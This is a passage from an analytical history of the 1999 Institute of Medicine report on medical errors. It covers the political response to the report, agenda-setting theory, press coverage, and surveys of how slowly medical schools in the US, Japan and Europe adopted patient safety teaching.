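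Later writers, including Leape and Millenson, have overstated this result by claiming that 51 percent of Americans were aware of the report or its conclusions. Only 42 percent of those surveyed could say that the report had described medical errors as a big problem, while 43 percent did not know enough to answer and 12 percent thought it had called the problem small. About a third knew that the committee wanted a new government center to work on errors. Almost exactly as many wrongly believed that it had recommended tougher malpractice laws, and 29 percent thought it had called for harsher punishment of doctors and nurses.

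These answers suggest that the number of deaths reached the public more reliably than the argument about systems did. According to Dartmouth's summary of an article by Susan Dentzer, a health correspondent for public television, she similarly wrote that little of the reporting went deeply into the committee's analysis of what causes errors. Leape recalls that journalists did mention faulty systems, but that the figure of 98,000 deaths so stunned their audience that people missed the point.

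### The response in Washington

Clinton spoke about the report in the White House Rose Garden on 7 December, eight days after its release. He ordered a federal task force to advise him within 60 days on how to carry out the recommendations. He also announced that the more than 300 private health plans covering federal employees would have to start safety programs. When a reporter asked whether the White House should have acted sooner, he replied that his administration had been working on the subject for three years, but that the report, "with its actual calculation of the numbers of lives lost," had focused everybody's attention, including his own (Clinton, 1999, *Remarks on Improving Health Care Quality and Ensuring Patient Safety*).

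Clinton had ordered the task force's formation in March 1998, according to *QuIC report urges national error reporting system* (2000), though Leape later remembered him creating it in response to the report. Congress had voted in November to renew and rename the federal agency where the committee wanted to house its new safety center, and Clinton signed that bill the day before his speech. The report therefore reached a government that already had a task force with the right remit and an agency ready to take on the work.

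The task force endorsed nearly all the recommendations. In February 2000, Clinton adopted the goal of halving preventable errors in five years, according to the White House's *Clinton-Gore Administration Announces New Actions to Improve Patient Safety* (2000). He asked for $20 million for research and the new center, less than the $30 million to $35 million the committee had proposed. He also promised rules requiring error reduction programs in the more than 6,000 hospitals that treat Medicare patients, mandatory reporting in military hospitals, and new standards for drug names and packaging. None of the main initiatives dealt with medical schools.

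The Senate held its first hearing on 13 December, although Congress was in recess and Arlen Specter, the subcommittee's chairman, was the only senator present. He opened with Lehman's death and King's amputation before he came to the statistics (U.S. Senate, *Medical Mistakes*, 2001). He called errors the fifth leading cause of death in the United States. John Eisenberg, who ran the renamed agency, told him that they ranked eighth, and added that "we would call it an epidemic" if error were a disease.

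There was no such agreement on the remedies. According to California Healthline's *MEDICAL ERRORS*, Specter and Nancy Dickey, a former president of the AMA, disagreed at the same hearing over whether the government should make health care workers report serious errors. Dickey said that mandatory reporting would not improve care. Members of Congress introduced six bills on medical errors in 2000, and Redhead notes that most of them had to be reintroduced in the next Congress. A federal law on error reporting did not take effect until July 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice*, it set up a voluntary system and kept the reports out of court. This was the part of the committee's reporting plan that doctors had least reason to oppose.

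### Indicators and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon presented a theory of why governments take up some problems and not others. He based it on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarizes the theory and proposes some changes to it.

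Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often work out long before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes the party balance, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally, an advocate can join a ready proposal to a recognized problem when the politics are favorable. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it usually closes quickly.

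A window can open when an indicator changes. An indicator is a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of crimes, that shows officials that a problem exists or is growing. But Kingdon thought that statistics are often not enough without something more dramatic, which he called a focusing event: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

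Birkland found this too broad to study systematically. In 1997 he proposed a narrower definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will focus until its effects appear, which he thought might take about two years.

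The table applies his criteria to the 1999 report and to two deaths from medical errors. Lehman died in Boston in 1994. Jesica Santillan, aged 17, died at Duke University Medical Center in February 2003 after surgeons gave her a heart and lungs from an incompatible donor.

| Criterion | The 1999 report | Lehman's overdose | Santillan's transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The news was sudden, but the deaths were not | Yes | Yes |
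| Relatively rare | No; 120 to 270 deaths a day on the committee's figures | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm falls on a definable place or community | No; it covered hospitals nationwide | Yes, one hospital | Yes, one hospital |
| Officials and the public learn of it together | Mostly, though researchers already knew | Mostly, though the hospital knew first | Mostly, though the hospital knew first |

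The report does not meet the test, because no disaster took place in November 1999 and the committee did not claim that hospitals had become more dangerous. It is much closer to an indicator. Clinton's answer in the Rose Garden supports this reading, since he credited the count of lives lost and mentioned no particular patient. DeLeo and colleagues add that public health problems usually reach the agenda through indicators, as evidence builds up.

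The figure was unusual even as an indicator. Officials normally notice an indicator because it has changed, but the committee's estimate was a single number, and the only earlier figures to compare it with were projections from the same New York charts. No one updated it each year, as the government does with traffic deaths, so there was no regular occasion for renewed concern. Santillan's death in 2003 provided an occasion, and the House passed a patient safety bill 18 days later. Redhead attributes that year's legislative activity to the national coverage of her case. The Senate did not follow, and the law was still more than two years away, so a true focusing event did not guarantee quick results either.

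The report fits Kingdon's broader definition better, because that definition includes symbols. He wrote that symbols catch on when they express something people already vaguely sense. In a 1997 survey that Millenson cites, 42 percent of respondents knew of a medical error that had affected them, a relative or a friend. The figure of 98,000 deaths gave such people a sense of the problem's national scale. But Birkland wants to drop symbols from the definition, because advocates constantly produce and promote them, whereas nobody can plan when a disaster will happen. The Institute's workshops and public relations firm are good examples of such promotion.

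DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp boundary between indicators and focusing events, since statistics that accumulate quickly can take over an agenda much as a disaster does. The 1999 report lies somewhere near that boundary, though its figures were old and only their publication was fast. "Focusing document" is a convenient term for a report that puts a known problem on the agenda through its evidence, authority and publicity, though the term is not standard in either theory.

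The theory also helps explain the uneven results in Washington. The problem became visible suddenly, and the policy stream already held an agency, a task force and ideas borrowed from aviation. Politicians in both parties wanted to be seen acting. Proposals that needed only an executive order or a modest budget moved within weeks. Mandatory reporting had organized opponents and no comparable group of supporters, and the attention did not last long enough to overcome the opposition.

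A rough comparison with two other Institute reports shows that authority alone was not enough to draw attention. In March 2001 the same committee published *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, its report on quality in general, and some people at the Institute expected a similar reaction. Millenson calls it a media dud. It had the same authority but few human stories and no death toll, and it opened with a long summary full of lists. An Institute report on cancer care from early 1999 had received only a few paragraphs from a wire service. A higher death toll was not enough either. According to a fifteenth-anniversary article on The Health Care Blog, estimates of 210,000 to more than 400,000 deaths a year had never attracted the same attention, though by then the public had already heard the basic claim.

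### The press and the Annenberg conference

Leape has written that the report started the patient safety movement, but he says in the same account that a movement was already under way and that this was one of the committee's reasons for choosing the subject. Both statements can be true if the report turned a small professional campaign into a national one. How much credit the report deserves depends on how far the campaign had come by November 1999 and who had promoted it.

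Millenson gives most of the credit to journalists. On 23 March 1995 the *Boston Globe* published a front-page story by Richard Knox about the death of Betsy Lehman, the newspaper's health columnist. Doctors at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute had meant her to receive a dose of a powerful chemotherapy drug spread over four days, but because the protocol was ambiguously worded, she received the whole dose on each day. When she died the previous December, the cause had seemed to be her cancer or its treatment. No clinician discovered the overdose, and clerks found it more than two months after her death during a routine review of records.

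Several other cases made the news at about the same time. A surgeon in Michigan removed the wrong breast, and a hospital in Tampa amputated the wrong foot of a man with diabetes. These stories came out while the AMA was asking Congress to limit doctors' liability for malpractice. Its president wrote to some 200 newspapers to say that such mistakes were isolated. Less than a year earlier, one of the AMA's scientific committees had reported that medication errors "are not rare events."

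In 1994, Lundberg had feared losing his job for publishing Leape, but the AMA changed course as its chances of winning new limits on lawsuits faded. Martin Hatlie, an AMA lawyer who worked on liability, persuaded its board to set up a National Patient Safety Foundation. The AMA presented the foundation in October 1996 at the Annenberg conference in California, which it sponsored with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. Leape and the psychologist James Reason gave the keynote addresses.

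In *Still Not Safe*, a history of patient safety, Wears and Sutcliffe (2019) agree that the conference came about because the scandals had made the AMA's campaign against lawsuits impossible to defend and medicine needed to "get on the right side of the issue." But they attribute much of what followed to the meeting itself. They write that a presentation there on the death of Ben Kolb spurred medical organizations to begin serious work on safety. A second, larger conference followed, with more researchers from outside medicine. Even so, Wears and Sutcliffe compare the interest in safety before the 1999 report to a cult, with a small group of passionate believers.

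Press coverage intensified in 1999. In March the *Boston Globe* ran a four-part series by Larry Tye, who had begun with a tip that a hospital was not reporting errors to the state as the law required. In September the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a series by Andrea Gerlin based on a 300-page list of incidents, claims and lawsuits at one hospital. The hospital's lawyers had accidentally put the list into the public record during a bankruptcy case. More than 20 other newspapers reprinted Gerlin's series. After the Institute's report came out, television producers and congressional staff used both series to find patients whose cases could illustrate the statistics.

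Millenson's strongest claim, in *In patient safety, compelling stories are waiting to be told*, is that the movement would not exist without media attention. He makes a good case that the press forced the AMA to act in 1995 and 1996, because the sequence of events is clear and the AMA had been saying the opposite a few months before. In Massachusetts, the state hospital association started a medication safety project within six months of Knox's article. The claim is weaker for 1999. Millenson describes newspaper articles on medication errors in the 1970s that never produced lasting outrage. He also describes Senate hearings in 1984 on differences in medical practice, after which the profession announced many projects and abandoned nearly all of them once reporters lost interest. News stories alone had also failed to make safety a national priority between 1995 and November 1999. The Institute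 supplied a national estimate and a list of demands addressed to named bodies, neither of which a newspaper series could easily provide.

Millenson, a former reporter, may be inclined to see the influence of reporters, and Leape, a member of the committee, may overrate its report. Their accounts also explain somewhat different things. The scandals and the Annenberg conference changed what leading medical organizations were willing to say in public, which probably made the response to the report less hostile than the response to Leape's article. Clinton remarked on "the lack of defensiveness" among the groups that joined him in the Rose Garden, and the American Hospital Association used the occasion to announce a safety campaign.

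### Why "error," and who took charge

Wears and Sutcliffe are more interested in the form the movement took than in who started it. Researchers had described injuries from medical care since the 1950s, at rates close to those reported fifty years later, and could have treated them as risks or hazards rather than errors. According to Wears and Sutcliffe, the Harvard investigators had not set out to study error, and of the four papers they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, only Leape's used the term. He took the concept from cognitive psychology and from research that followed the Three Mile Island accident, and presented it in a way that doctors could easily take in.

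Part of their explanation for the word's success comes from Sidney Dekker, a psychologist who distinguished four kinds of question that people ask after an accident: what happened, how to prevent it next time, whether anyone broke the rules, and why the victim had to suffer. Answering one tends to leave the people asking the others dissatisfied. "Error" seems to answer all four, because it names a cause that somebody could prevent and implies that someone did wrong and that the suffering was the result.

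Wears and Sutcliffe give five reasons for the rise of patient safety: a public less tolerant of risk, the growth of health care into something like an industry, the relabeling of harm as error, a brief contribution from safety scientists, and the medical profession's wish to keep control of its own affairs. They argue that the last reason determined who led the reform. Control passed to clinicians turned managers, who favored standard procedures and measurement. Specialists in psychology and engineering, whose ideas had given the movement much of its promise, lost influence as official programs multiplied. In *The Health Care Industry Needs to Be More Honest About Medical Errors*, published in *Time* for the report's twentieth anniversary, Sutcliffe (2019) complained that the managers' remedies amounted to checklists, posters and hand-sanitizing stations, while drugs with confusingly similar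 names remained in use.

Some facts from 1999 fit this account. Fourteen of the committee's 19 members were physicians, and no member's listed post was in psychology or human factors engineering, although the committee relied heavily on both fields. The survey answers about punishment also suggest that the word "error" made many people think of someone to blame, whatever the committee intended.

The claim about motives is harder to establish. The journalists at the Institute's workshop recommended "medical error" because the public would understand it, which would be reason enough for the committee to use the term even if nobody was thinking about who would control reform. Leape had adopted it years earlier to argue against blaming individuals. Managers may well have found the term useful later without having had much to do with choosing it. Comparing the United States with another country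 could help separate these explanations, but Wears and Sutcliffe report that events in Britain soon took a similar course, so Britain would not offer much contrast.

### Publications and research money after 1999

Stelfox and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure the report's influence by studying medical publications and federal research awards. They searched MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, for English-language articles published in the five years before and the five years after the report. Four reviewers who did not know the study's hypotheses read the titles and abstracts and kept the 5,514 articles, from 1,095 journals, that were mainly about patient safety or medical errors. They sorted the research awards in the same way.

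The researchers then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which estimates the trend before a known date and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. This is better than simply comparing averages, which would make any growth that was already happening look like an effect of the report.

| Measure | Average, five years before | Average, five years after | Change in level, allowing for the earlier trend |
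|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles per 100,000 MEDLINE publications | 59 | 164 | Up 64% immediately |
| Original safety research per 100,000 MEDLINE publications | 24 | 41 | Down 21% immediately |
| Safety awards per 100,000 federal biomedical research awards | 5 | 141 | No significant change until fiscal 2001, then up 569% |

Safety articles were already increasing by 3 percent a quarter before the report. At that rate, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 over 20 quarters, and the average in the second period would have been roughly 107 instead of the actual 164. On this rough calculation, a little under half of the increase continues a trend that began before November 1999. This supports those who say that the movement was already under way, while the sudden jump of 64 percent supports Leape.

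Original research had also been growing by 3 percent a quarter before the report. At that rate, its average would have risen from 24 to about 43 without the report, slightly more than the 41 it reached. The immediate fall of 21 percent may have been partly due to studies taking years to produce, rather than the days needed for an editorial. Growth then increased from 3 to 5 percent a quarter. Over the full five years, though, the report seems to have increased commentary far more than the number of new studies.

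The subjects of the articles also changed. Malpractice, the most common topic before the report, fell from 6 percent of safety articles to 2 percent. Organizational culture rose from 1 percent to 5 percent and became the most common topic. Stelfox and colleagues saw this as a shift from blame towards systems. The committee would have wanted such a shift, but these are small shares of a very mixed literature.

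The study cannot prove that the report caused any of this, because the whole medical literature was exposed to the report at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Data on a related subject that the report did not discuss might have shown whether other topics were also growing, but the researchers did not include any. Other events around the same time could also have contributed, including the newspaper series of 1999 and *An Organisation with a Memory*, a British government report on the same problem published in June 2000. Stelfox and colleagues mentioned the British report and described their result as an association.

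The search also depended partly on words such as "safety" and "error." Once those words became fashionable, doctors writing about surgical complications had good reason to put them in their titles, so the search might have found an article from 2002 but missed one from 1996 with much the same content. The reviewers could not correct for this because they judged each article by its title and abstract.

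The link is easiest to trace for the research awards. Safety awards had been growing by 62 percent a year before the report, but from a very small base of about five in every 100,000 awards, or roughly 18 in five years. The number stayed close to that trend through fiscal 2000, whose budget Congress had largely settled before the report appeared. In fiscal 2001, the first full budget cycle after the report, Congress gave the federal agency about $50 million for patient safety, and the rate of awards rose almost sevenfold. Other pressures may have influenced the decision to spend the money, but the committee had asked for it, Clinton had cited the committee's figures when he promised it, and the rise in awards coincided with the new budget.

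## Surveys and course counts of how slowly medical schools responded

Congress funded safety research within two budget years of the report, and journals published commentary on it almost at once. To teach safety, however, a medical school had to find hours in a crowded timetable and someone qualified to teach it. No national body kept a continuous count of the schools that did. The evidence consists of a handful of surveys and database searches from 2000 to 2012, with different definitions of safety teaching, and some later data on related subjects.

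### Clerkships in the spring of 2000

A few months after the report came out, researchers at Georgetown University surveyed the directors of internal medicine clerkships about adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug. They chose internal medicine because students spent an average of 12 weeks there, longer than in any other required clinical placement. The results, from 79 programs, appeared as a research letter in *JAMA* in September 2001. AHRQ, the federal agency that sponsored the survey, gave the main findings in a press release, *Very Few Students in American Medical Schools Receive Training about Adverse Drug Events* (2001).

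Only 16 percent of the programs included formal lectures on adverse drug events. Thirty-five percent of the directors had little or no familiarity with *To Err Is Human*. About half of American adults had told pollsters that they closely followed news of the report. The two questions differ, but one might have expected more of the directors to know the report, since they train doctors.

After reading a brief summary of the report, 83 percent of the directors agreed that closer surveillance and more training should help to reduce adverse drug events. Sixty-five percent said they would add an hour or two on the subject if somebody supplied slides or an internet module, and 41 percent would have welcomed an outside speaker. Their answers didn't commit them to anything, so they are better evidence of goodwill than of what the directors later did.

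The release gives no response rate. The country had about 125 medical schools, so if each had one program, the 79 programs would be a little over 60 percent of the total. Directors who didn't respond were probably no better informed than those who did, in which case 35 percent is somewhat low.

The 16 percent figure covers only lectures on drug complications, which are one kind of injury from medical care. A clerkship without such a lecture might still have taught students to prevent infections or check a patient's identity, and students also learn a good deal about drugs at the bedside. Most schools would have planned the 1999–2000 year before the report appeared, so the survey is best treated as an approximate baseline, and no closer one exists.

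The same team published a longer paper in January 2002 that added answers from the directors of 200 internal medicine residencies. According to AHRQ's *Medical schools and residency programs should provide more training on preventing adverse drug reactions*, 64 percent of the residencies had formal lectures on adverse drug reactions, so a young doctor was far more likely to hear about the subject in residency than in medical school. Fifty-three percent of the medical schools had no clinical rotation that covered either clinical pharmacology or adverse drug reactions. According to *News Briefs* (2002), only 8 percent of the rotations that did exist were mandatory. Assuming one rotation per school, about 4 percent of schools required one.

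The researchers thought licensing examinations were partly to blame, because examiners put little emphasis on drug reactions and so gave teachers little reason to spend time on them. Some teachers also had little practice reporting reactions, since a quarter of the program directors had never reported one.

### Textbooks and the AAMC's course database

Kane, Brannen and Kern (2008), in *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States*, looked for signs of the report's influence in written materials rather than surveying opinions. They began with 28 standard textbooks from nine specialties, choosing at least two in each after consulting a reference librarian and course directors. They searched the table of contents and index of each book's latest edition for terms such as "patient safety," "medical error" and "quality improvement."

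Fifteen of the 28 books, or 54 percent, contained at least one of the terms. Ten had whole chapters on safety or quality, ranging from 3 to 41 pages. Every anesthesia and emergency medicine textbook covered the subject, but no neurology textbook did. Coverage was inconsistent in the books on surgery, obstetrics and critical care, although errors in these fields can do great harm.

Eleven of the 15 books cited *To Err Is Human*, which is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that the report influenced what students read. The growth in coverage is harder to attribute to the report. Kane and colleagues could find earlier editions of 12 of the books, and the subject was new in about six of those. A few of the "earlier" editions were also published after 1999. The search would also have missed a discussion of errors in, for example, a chapter on blood transfusion if it was not indexed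 under one of the chosen terms.

To count courses, the three researchers searched the Curriculum Management and Information Tool (CurrMIT), a password-protected AAMC database in which medical schools describe what they teach. They looked for "patient safety" one graduating class at a time, starting with 2008 and working backwards until they found nothing. The entries stopped at the class of 2004. For the classes of 2007 and 2008, 13 of the 125 US medical schools (10.4 percent) listed the subject in a required or elective course. They also searched for "medication error," "human error" and "adverse event" but found no additional schools.

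The figure of 13 may be too high, because Kane and colleagues read the course descriptions and found that many of the courses had no content that fitted the Institute of Medicine's definition of patient safety. But the database also missed some teaching. New York Medical College required its third-year students to complete a curriculum on medical errors starting in the 2000–01 academic year, and the researchers cite a published evaluation of it. The first of these students would have graduated in 2002, two years before the first entry in the database. The researchers acknowledged that schools may have abbreviated what they sent to the AAMC or filed the subject under another name. The number of schools with entries rose every year after 2004, though more careful record keeping could explain some of the rise.

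### Clerkship directors in 2006 and 2012

The best evidence of change over time comes from two surveys of internal medicine clerkship directors, six years apart. *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009) reports the 2006 survey, which was mailed to the 110 schools that belonged to the directors' professional association and drew 83 replies. Twenty-five percent of respondents said their school had an explicit patient safety curriculum, while 72 percent thought students should learn the subject in medical school. Nearly half of the directors therefore believed medical students should learn patient safety but either worked at schools that did not formally teach it or did not know that their school did.

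All of the schools with a curriculum used lectures and small groups, more often in the years before students start work on the wards. Some of the content dealt with reporting incidents and analyzing errors, which is close to what the Institute of Medicine committee had in mind. Other parts covered clearer drug orders, national safety goals, and using guidelines and order templates to standardize care.

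Jain, Aiyer and colleagues (2020), in *A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education*, added 13 safety questions to the association's 2012 survey. Ninety-nine directors responded (82 percent), and 41 reported a curriculum. The paper gives this as 45.6 percent, which implies that about 90 people answered the question. Only 15 directors, or 20 percent of those who gave an opinion, were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the clerkship.

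The rise from 25 to 45.6 percent is too large to put down to chance, but the schools that did not answer leave some doubt. The true figures would be about 19 percent in 2006 and 34 percent in 2012 if none of the missing schools had a curriculum, and about 44 and 60 percent if all of them did. The increase disappears only if most of the schools missing in 2006 had a curriculum and most of those missing in 2012 did not, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. It is more likely that directors had come to use the word "curriculum" more loosely. Safety was a familiar subject by 2012, and a director who would not have called two lectures a curriculum in 2006 might have done so by then.

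### Why 10.4 percent and 25 percent can both be right

*American Medical News*, a newspaper for doctors, reported in *Safety on the syllabus* (2010) that two-thirds of the 126 medical schools surveyed by the LCME, the accreditor of MD programs, included patient safety in at least one required course in 2007–08. That would be about 84 schools, compared with the 13 in the AAMC's database for the same period.

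| Count | Source of the answer | What counted as safety teaching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search, classes of 2007 and 2008 | Course descriptions filed by schools | A chosen term in a required or elective course | 10.4% of 125 schools |
| Clerkship directors' survey, 2006 | One internist at each school | An explicit patient safety curriculum | 25% of 83 schools |
| LCME questionnaire, 2007–08 | The schools' own returns | Patient safety in at least one required course | About 67% of 126 schools |

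If a pharmacologist at a school spends one hour of a required course on prescribing errors, whoever completes the LCME's questionnaire can truthfully tick the box for patient safety. The clerkship director would probably say that the school has no explicit curriculum, and may never have heard of the lecture. The database entry might read "Principles of Pharmacology," with no mention of safety. The school would then count as teaching safety in one study but not in the other two.

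The people who supplied the answers also differed in knowledge and motive. Clerkship directors know their own clerkship best, but most of the teaching that Alper and colleagues found took place before students reached it. A school answering its accreditor has some reason to judge its own teaching generously, while an administrator entering course descriptions in a database may have little reason to add the keywords that a search would need. The populations also differed slightly, because the directors' survey included Canadian schools and the database search did not.

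Of the three figures, the 25 percent figure seems the most useful for judging whether schools treated patient safety as a subject in its own right. The LCME figure is a reasonable guide to how many had at least mentioned it. The 10.4 percent figure is the least reliable because it depends heavily on how schools filled in a form, and it should not be quoted as the share of schools that taught safety.

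None of these counts distinguishes a single lecture from a four-year program if both meet its criterion. They don't include teaching hours or any assessment of the teaching, and nobody tested the students. *Safety on the syllabus* quotes David Nash, dean of the school of population health at Thomas Jefferson University, who estimated that the typical student got "one day in four years" of formal teaching from an expert in quality and safety. Nash was campaigning for more such teaching, and the article cites no data for his estimate. Caitlin Schaninger, who was about to graduate from the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that she could not think of any dedicated time when her whole class had covered these topics. She had helped start a campus chapter of the Open School, which offered free online courses in safety and quality and by then had chapters on 204 campuses.

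### What stood in the way

Jain and colleagues asked about barriers in the 2012 survey, and directors could name more than one.

| Barrier | Directors who named it | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of faculty time | 57 | 78.1% |
| Lack of trained faculty | 47 | 65.3% |
| No mandate from the dean's office | 27 | 38.0% |

Only a little over 70 of the 99 directors answered these questions, and any busy teacher might complain of a lack of time. The shortage of trained faculty is a more specific complaint, and other accounts support it. In 2010 the educators interviewed for *Safety on the syllabus* agreed that it was the biggest challenge. Most senior doctors had qualified before safety existed as a subject. Robert Bonow, the chief of cardiology at a Chicago hospital, graduated in 1973. He had served on several bodies that wrote clinical guidelines and quality measures, but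 he said he had picked up his knowledge of the field "by osmosis," and he decided to take a master's degree in health care quality and patient safety. Northwestern University started what was thought to be the first such program in 2006, and at least four other universities had followed by 2010. Few people could therefore have held a formal qualification in the subject when the 2006 survey went out.

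This kind of shortage persists because students who never study safety become residents and then faculty who cannot teach it, unless a school hires from outside medicine or sends its staff away to learn. Ready-made lectures, which 65 percent of directors said in 2000 they would use, could fill part of the gap, but a doctor reading out someone else's slides is likely to struggle with questions about them.

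The dean's office came third on the list, but it may matter more than 38 percent suggests. A clerkship director controls a few weeks of a student's training. Only the school as a whole can move hours from one subject to another or pay a surgeon to teach instead of operating, so some of the directors who complained about time were describing a decision the dean could have changed. Nash compared the curriculum to a barge so overloaded that it would sink. He proposed cutting ten lectures on the heart muscle cell to six and giving some of the time to safety. Even that small change would need the agreement of the people who give those lectures, or somebody with the authority to overrule them.

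Timing was another difficulty. Wendy Madigosky, who directed a course on clinical skills at the University of Colorado, told the newspaper that safety can feel abstract to students who have not yet worked with patients. She had found that examples of real errors helped. But if schools wait until the clerkships to teach safety, it has to compete with the demands of a working ward.

### American figures since 2018

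No US figure from 2018 to 2026 appears comparable with the 25 percent of 2006 or the 45.6 percent of 2012. Medical schools now report far more about their teaching than they did when Kane searched CurrMIT, but the reporting systems have changed repeatedly.

The LCME's annual questionnaire comes closest. Between 2018 and 2021, the LCME asked schools to tick the topics they included in required courses before the clerkships, in required clerkships, or in both. The wording changed for 2021–22. According to the AAMC's *Curriculum Reports*, which publishes the results, topic names can vary from year to year and some topics were not on the form every time. The question developed from the one that produced the two-thirds figure and has the same weakness, since one lecture is enough for a tick. The answers may be even less informative than they once were, because a school that reported teaching no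 patient safety would now be admitting a violation of accreditation requirements. *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety*, a study at several medical schools, notes that American schools must now provide basic instruction in the subject to satisfy their accreditors.

The AAMC also collected detailed course data through its Curriculum Inventory from 2012 to 2022, and since 2023 it has run a new survey jointly with the association of osteopathic medical schools. Curriculum deans and other authorized users at member institutions receive the full results. The AAMC publishes short reports on selected topics. The nine it featured in late 2026 covered subjects such as anatomy, nutrition, addiction and accelerated degrees, but none was on patient safety.

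Some of the featured reports suggest that schools can sometimes fit a new subject into a full timetable. All of the schools that answered a recent survey included nutrition in their required curricula, up from 89 percent five years earlier. According to the AAMC, the share that taught students about artificial intelligence rose from 53 percent to 77 percent in a single year, although only the later survey included Canadian schools. These figures count schools that cover a topic at all, so they are comparable to the LCME's two-thirds rather than the clerkship directors' 25 percent. Almost eight years after *To Err Is Human*, a third of schools could not say they covered patient safety at all.

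The most thorough recent study concerns a broader field, health systems science, which includes teamwork, quality improvement, health policy, population health and the value of care. The AMA commissioned 15-minute interviews with curriculum leaders in 2020 and 2021, with an online form for those it could not reach. Musick reports in *Challenges and Barriers to Integrating Health Systems Science in Medical School Curricula* that 140 of 155 schools took part. The analysts checked the responses against school websites and other public information, which they also used to assess schools that had not responded.

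They judged that 47 percent of schools had integrated the field meaningfully. Robeznieks, in *How health systems science transforms future-physician training*, breaks this down into 14 percent with deep integration and 33 percent with moderate integration. At 28 percent of schools the material was isolated from the rest of the curriculum, and at 25 percent it was sparse. The 47 percent and the 45.6 percent of 2012 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing changed in those eight years. A school could earn a good rating for its teaching on costs and population health while teaching little about errors. The AMA also has an interest in the result, because it funds work on health systems science and publishes a textbook on it.

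The study is useful here mainly for its method, which graded the depth of teaching and did not rely entirely on schools' own reports. To overcome the obstacles they faced, curriculum leaders wanted more timetable space, expert help, teaching materials and faculty training, much as the clerkship directors had in 2012.

### Japan and Europe

Two hospital accidents in early 1999, before the American report, gave Japan its own reasons to take up patient safety. In January, surgeons at Yokohama City University Hospital confused two patients, operating on the heart of the one with lung disease and the lung of the one with heart disease. In February, a nurse at Hiroo General Hospital mistakenly injected a patient with antiseptic, and the patient died immediately. Prosecutors brought criminal charges in both cases. The education ministry added patient safety to its model curriculum for medical schools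 in 2008.

In April 2010, Maeda, Kamishiraki and Starkey sent a questionnaire to the deans of all 80 Japanese medical schools, to pass on to whoever ran safety teaching. Forty-eight schools (60 percent) replied. Forty-seven of them covered patient safety in some form, but only 14 of those required a course devoted to it (*Patient safety education at Japanese medical schools*, 2012).

As in the United States, the figure is high under the looser definition and below a third under the stricter one. The Japanese results do not prove that Japan was far ahead, because they come from 2010, they leave out 32 schools, and a school with nothing to report had less reason to return the form.

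Unlike the American surveys, the Japanese survey measured teaching time. Public schools taught safety for an average of 9.6 hours over the whole degree, and private schools for 8.1. Of the 44 schools that reported their hours, 17 taught it for less than five. Maeda and colleagues thought covering the subject took at least 22.5 hours, one standard Japanese course unit, and few schools reached that.

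All 47 schools used lectures. Nineteen held group discussions, seven ran simulations and five used role play. The topics seem to reflect the prosecutions of 1999. About four-fifths of the schools covered civil liability for errors, and nearly as many covered criminal prosecution. Only 11 taught root cause analysis, a structured method for working out why an accident happened.

Every two years, the association of Japanese medical schools published a list of courses, some with their hours. Yokohama City University, where the surgeons had confused the two patients, listed more time for safety than any other school, with 33 hours in 2005, 45 in 2007 and 52.5 in 2009. One school's hours are not enough to show that an accident at a school has more effect than a national guideline, and most schools on the list gave no hours. But Maeda and colleagues also found no significant difference in hours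 between public schools, which usually adopt the ministry's guidelines first, and private ones. They suggested that public pressure might have mattered more than the guidelines.

Sánchez-García, Saurín-Morán and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety topics, especially the second victim phenomenon, are neglected...*, searched university websites in 29 European countries in the summer of 2022. They chose universities at random but dropped most of those that did not publish their curricula, which left 44 medical schools. Two people independently checked each site for seven topics, using machine translation where necessary.

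They state that 60 percent of the medical schools covered no patient safety topic. Their own table does not support this.

| Topic | Medical schools that covered it (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Communication between professions | 34 (77.3%) |
| Quality of care | 17 (38.6%) |
| Patient safety | 16 (36.4%) |
| Adverse events | 8 (18.2%) |
| Risk management | 4 (9.1%) |
| Safe practices | 3 (6.8%) |
| Second victims (staff traumatized by an error) | 1 (2.3%) |

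If 34 of 44 schools taught communication between professions, at most 10 schools, or 23 percent, covered none of the seven topics. The 60 percent is probably a rounded count of the schools without an entry under "patient safety" itself, which was 28 of 44, or 64 percent. That is still a poor result for a subject prominent for two decades, but it is a weaker finding about European schools than "no safety topic" would be. Sánchez-García and colleagues counted communication only where a course linked it to patient care, so it was a fair topic to include. They were also right that a school can teach it without teaching much about why accidents happen.

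Whether Spanish medical faculties appear to teach patient safety depends on how many topics they must cover to count. *Evaluating the Integration of Patient Safety in Medical Training in Spain* compared the 2023–24 course outlines of 38 of the country's 49 medical faculties with 11 topics recommended by the World Health Organization. Eighty-two percent of the faculties covered at least one topic, but 56 percent covered only one to three.

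### What students report

In *Patient Safety 'Through Undergraduate Medical Students' Eyes'* (2025), Pappa, Xymitidis and colleagues invited all students at the medical school in Thessaloniki, Greece, to answer a questionnaire in the winter of 2023–24, and 638 (32 percent) did. On a five-point scale, these students rated their knowledge of how to report an error at 1.8 and their knowledge of what should happen after one at 2.4. About 93 percent wanted more training in safety.

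Students in the clinical years rated their knowledge of how to report an error at 1.9, against 1.8 for preclinical students, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinical students rated their safety education 4.1 out of 10, while the preclinical students rated theirs 6.6. Almost half of all the students believed they had witnessed an error during their training. Clinical students seem to have seen mistakes on the wards without learning what to do about them.

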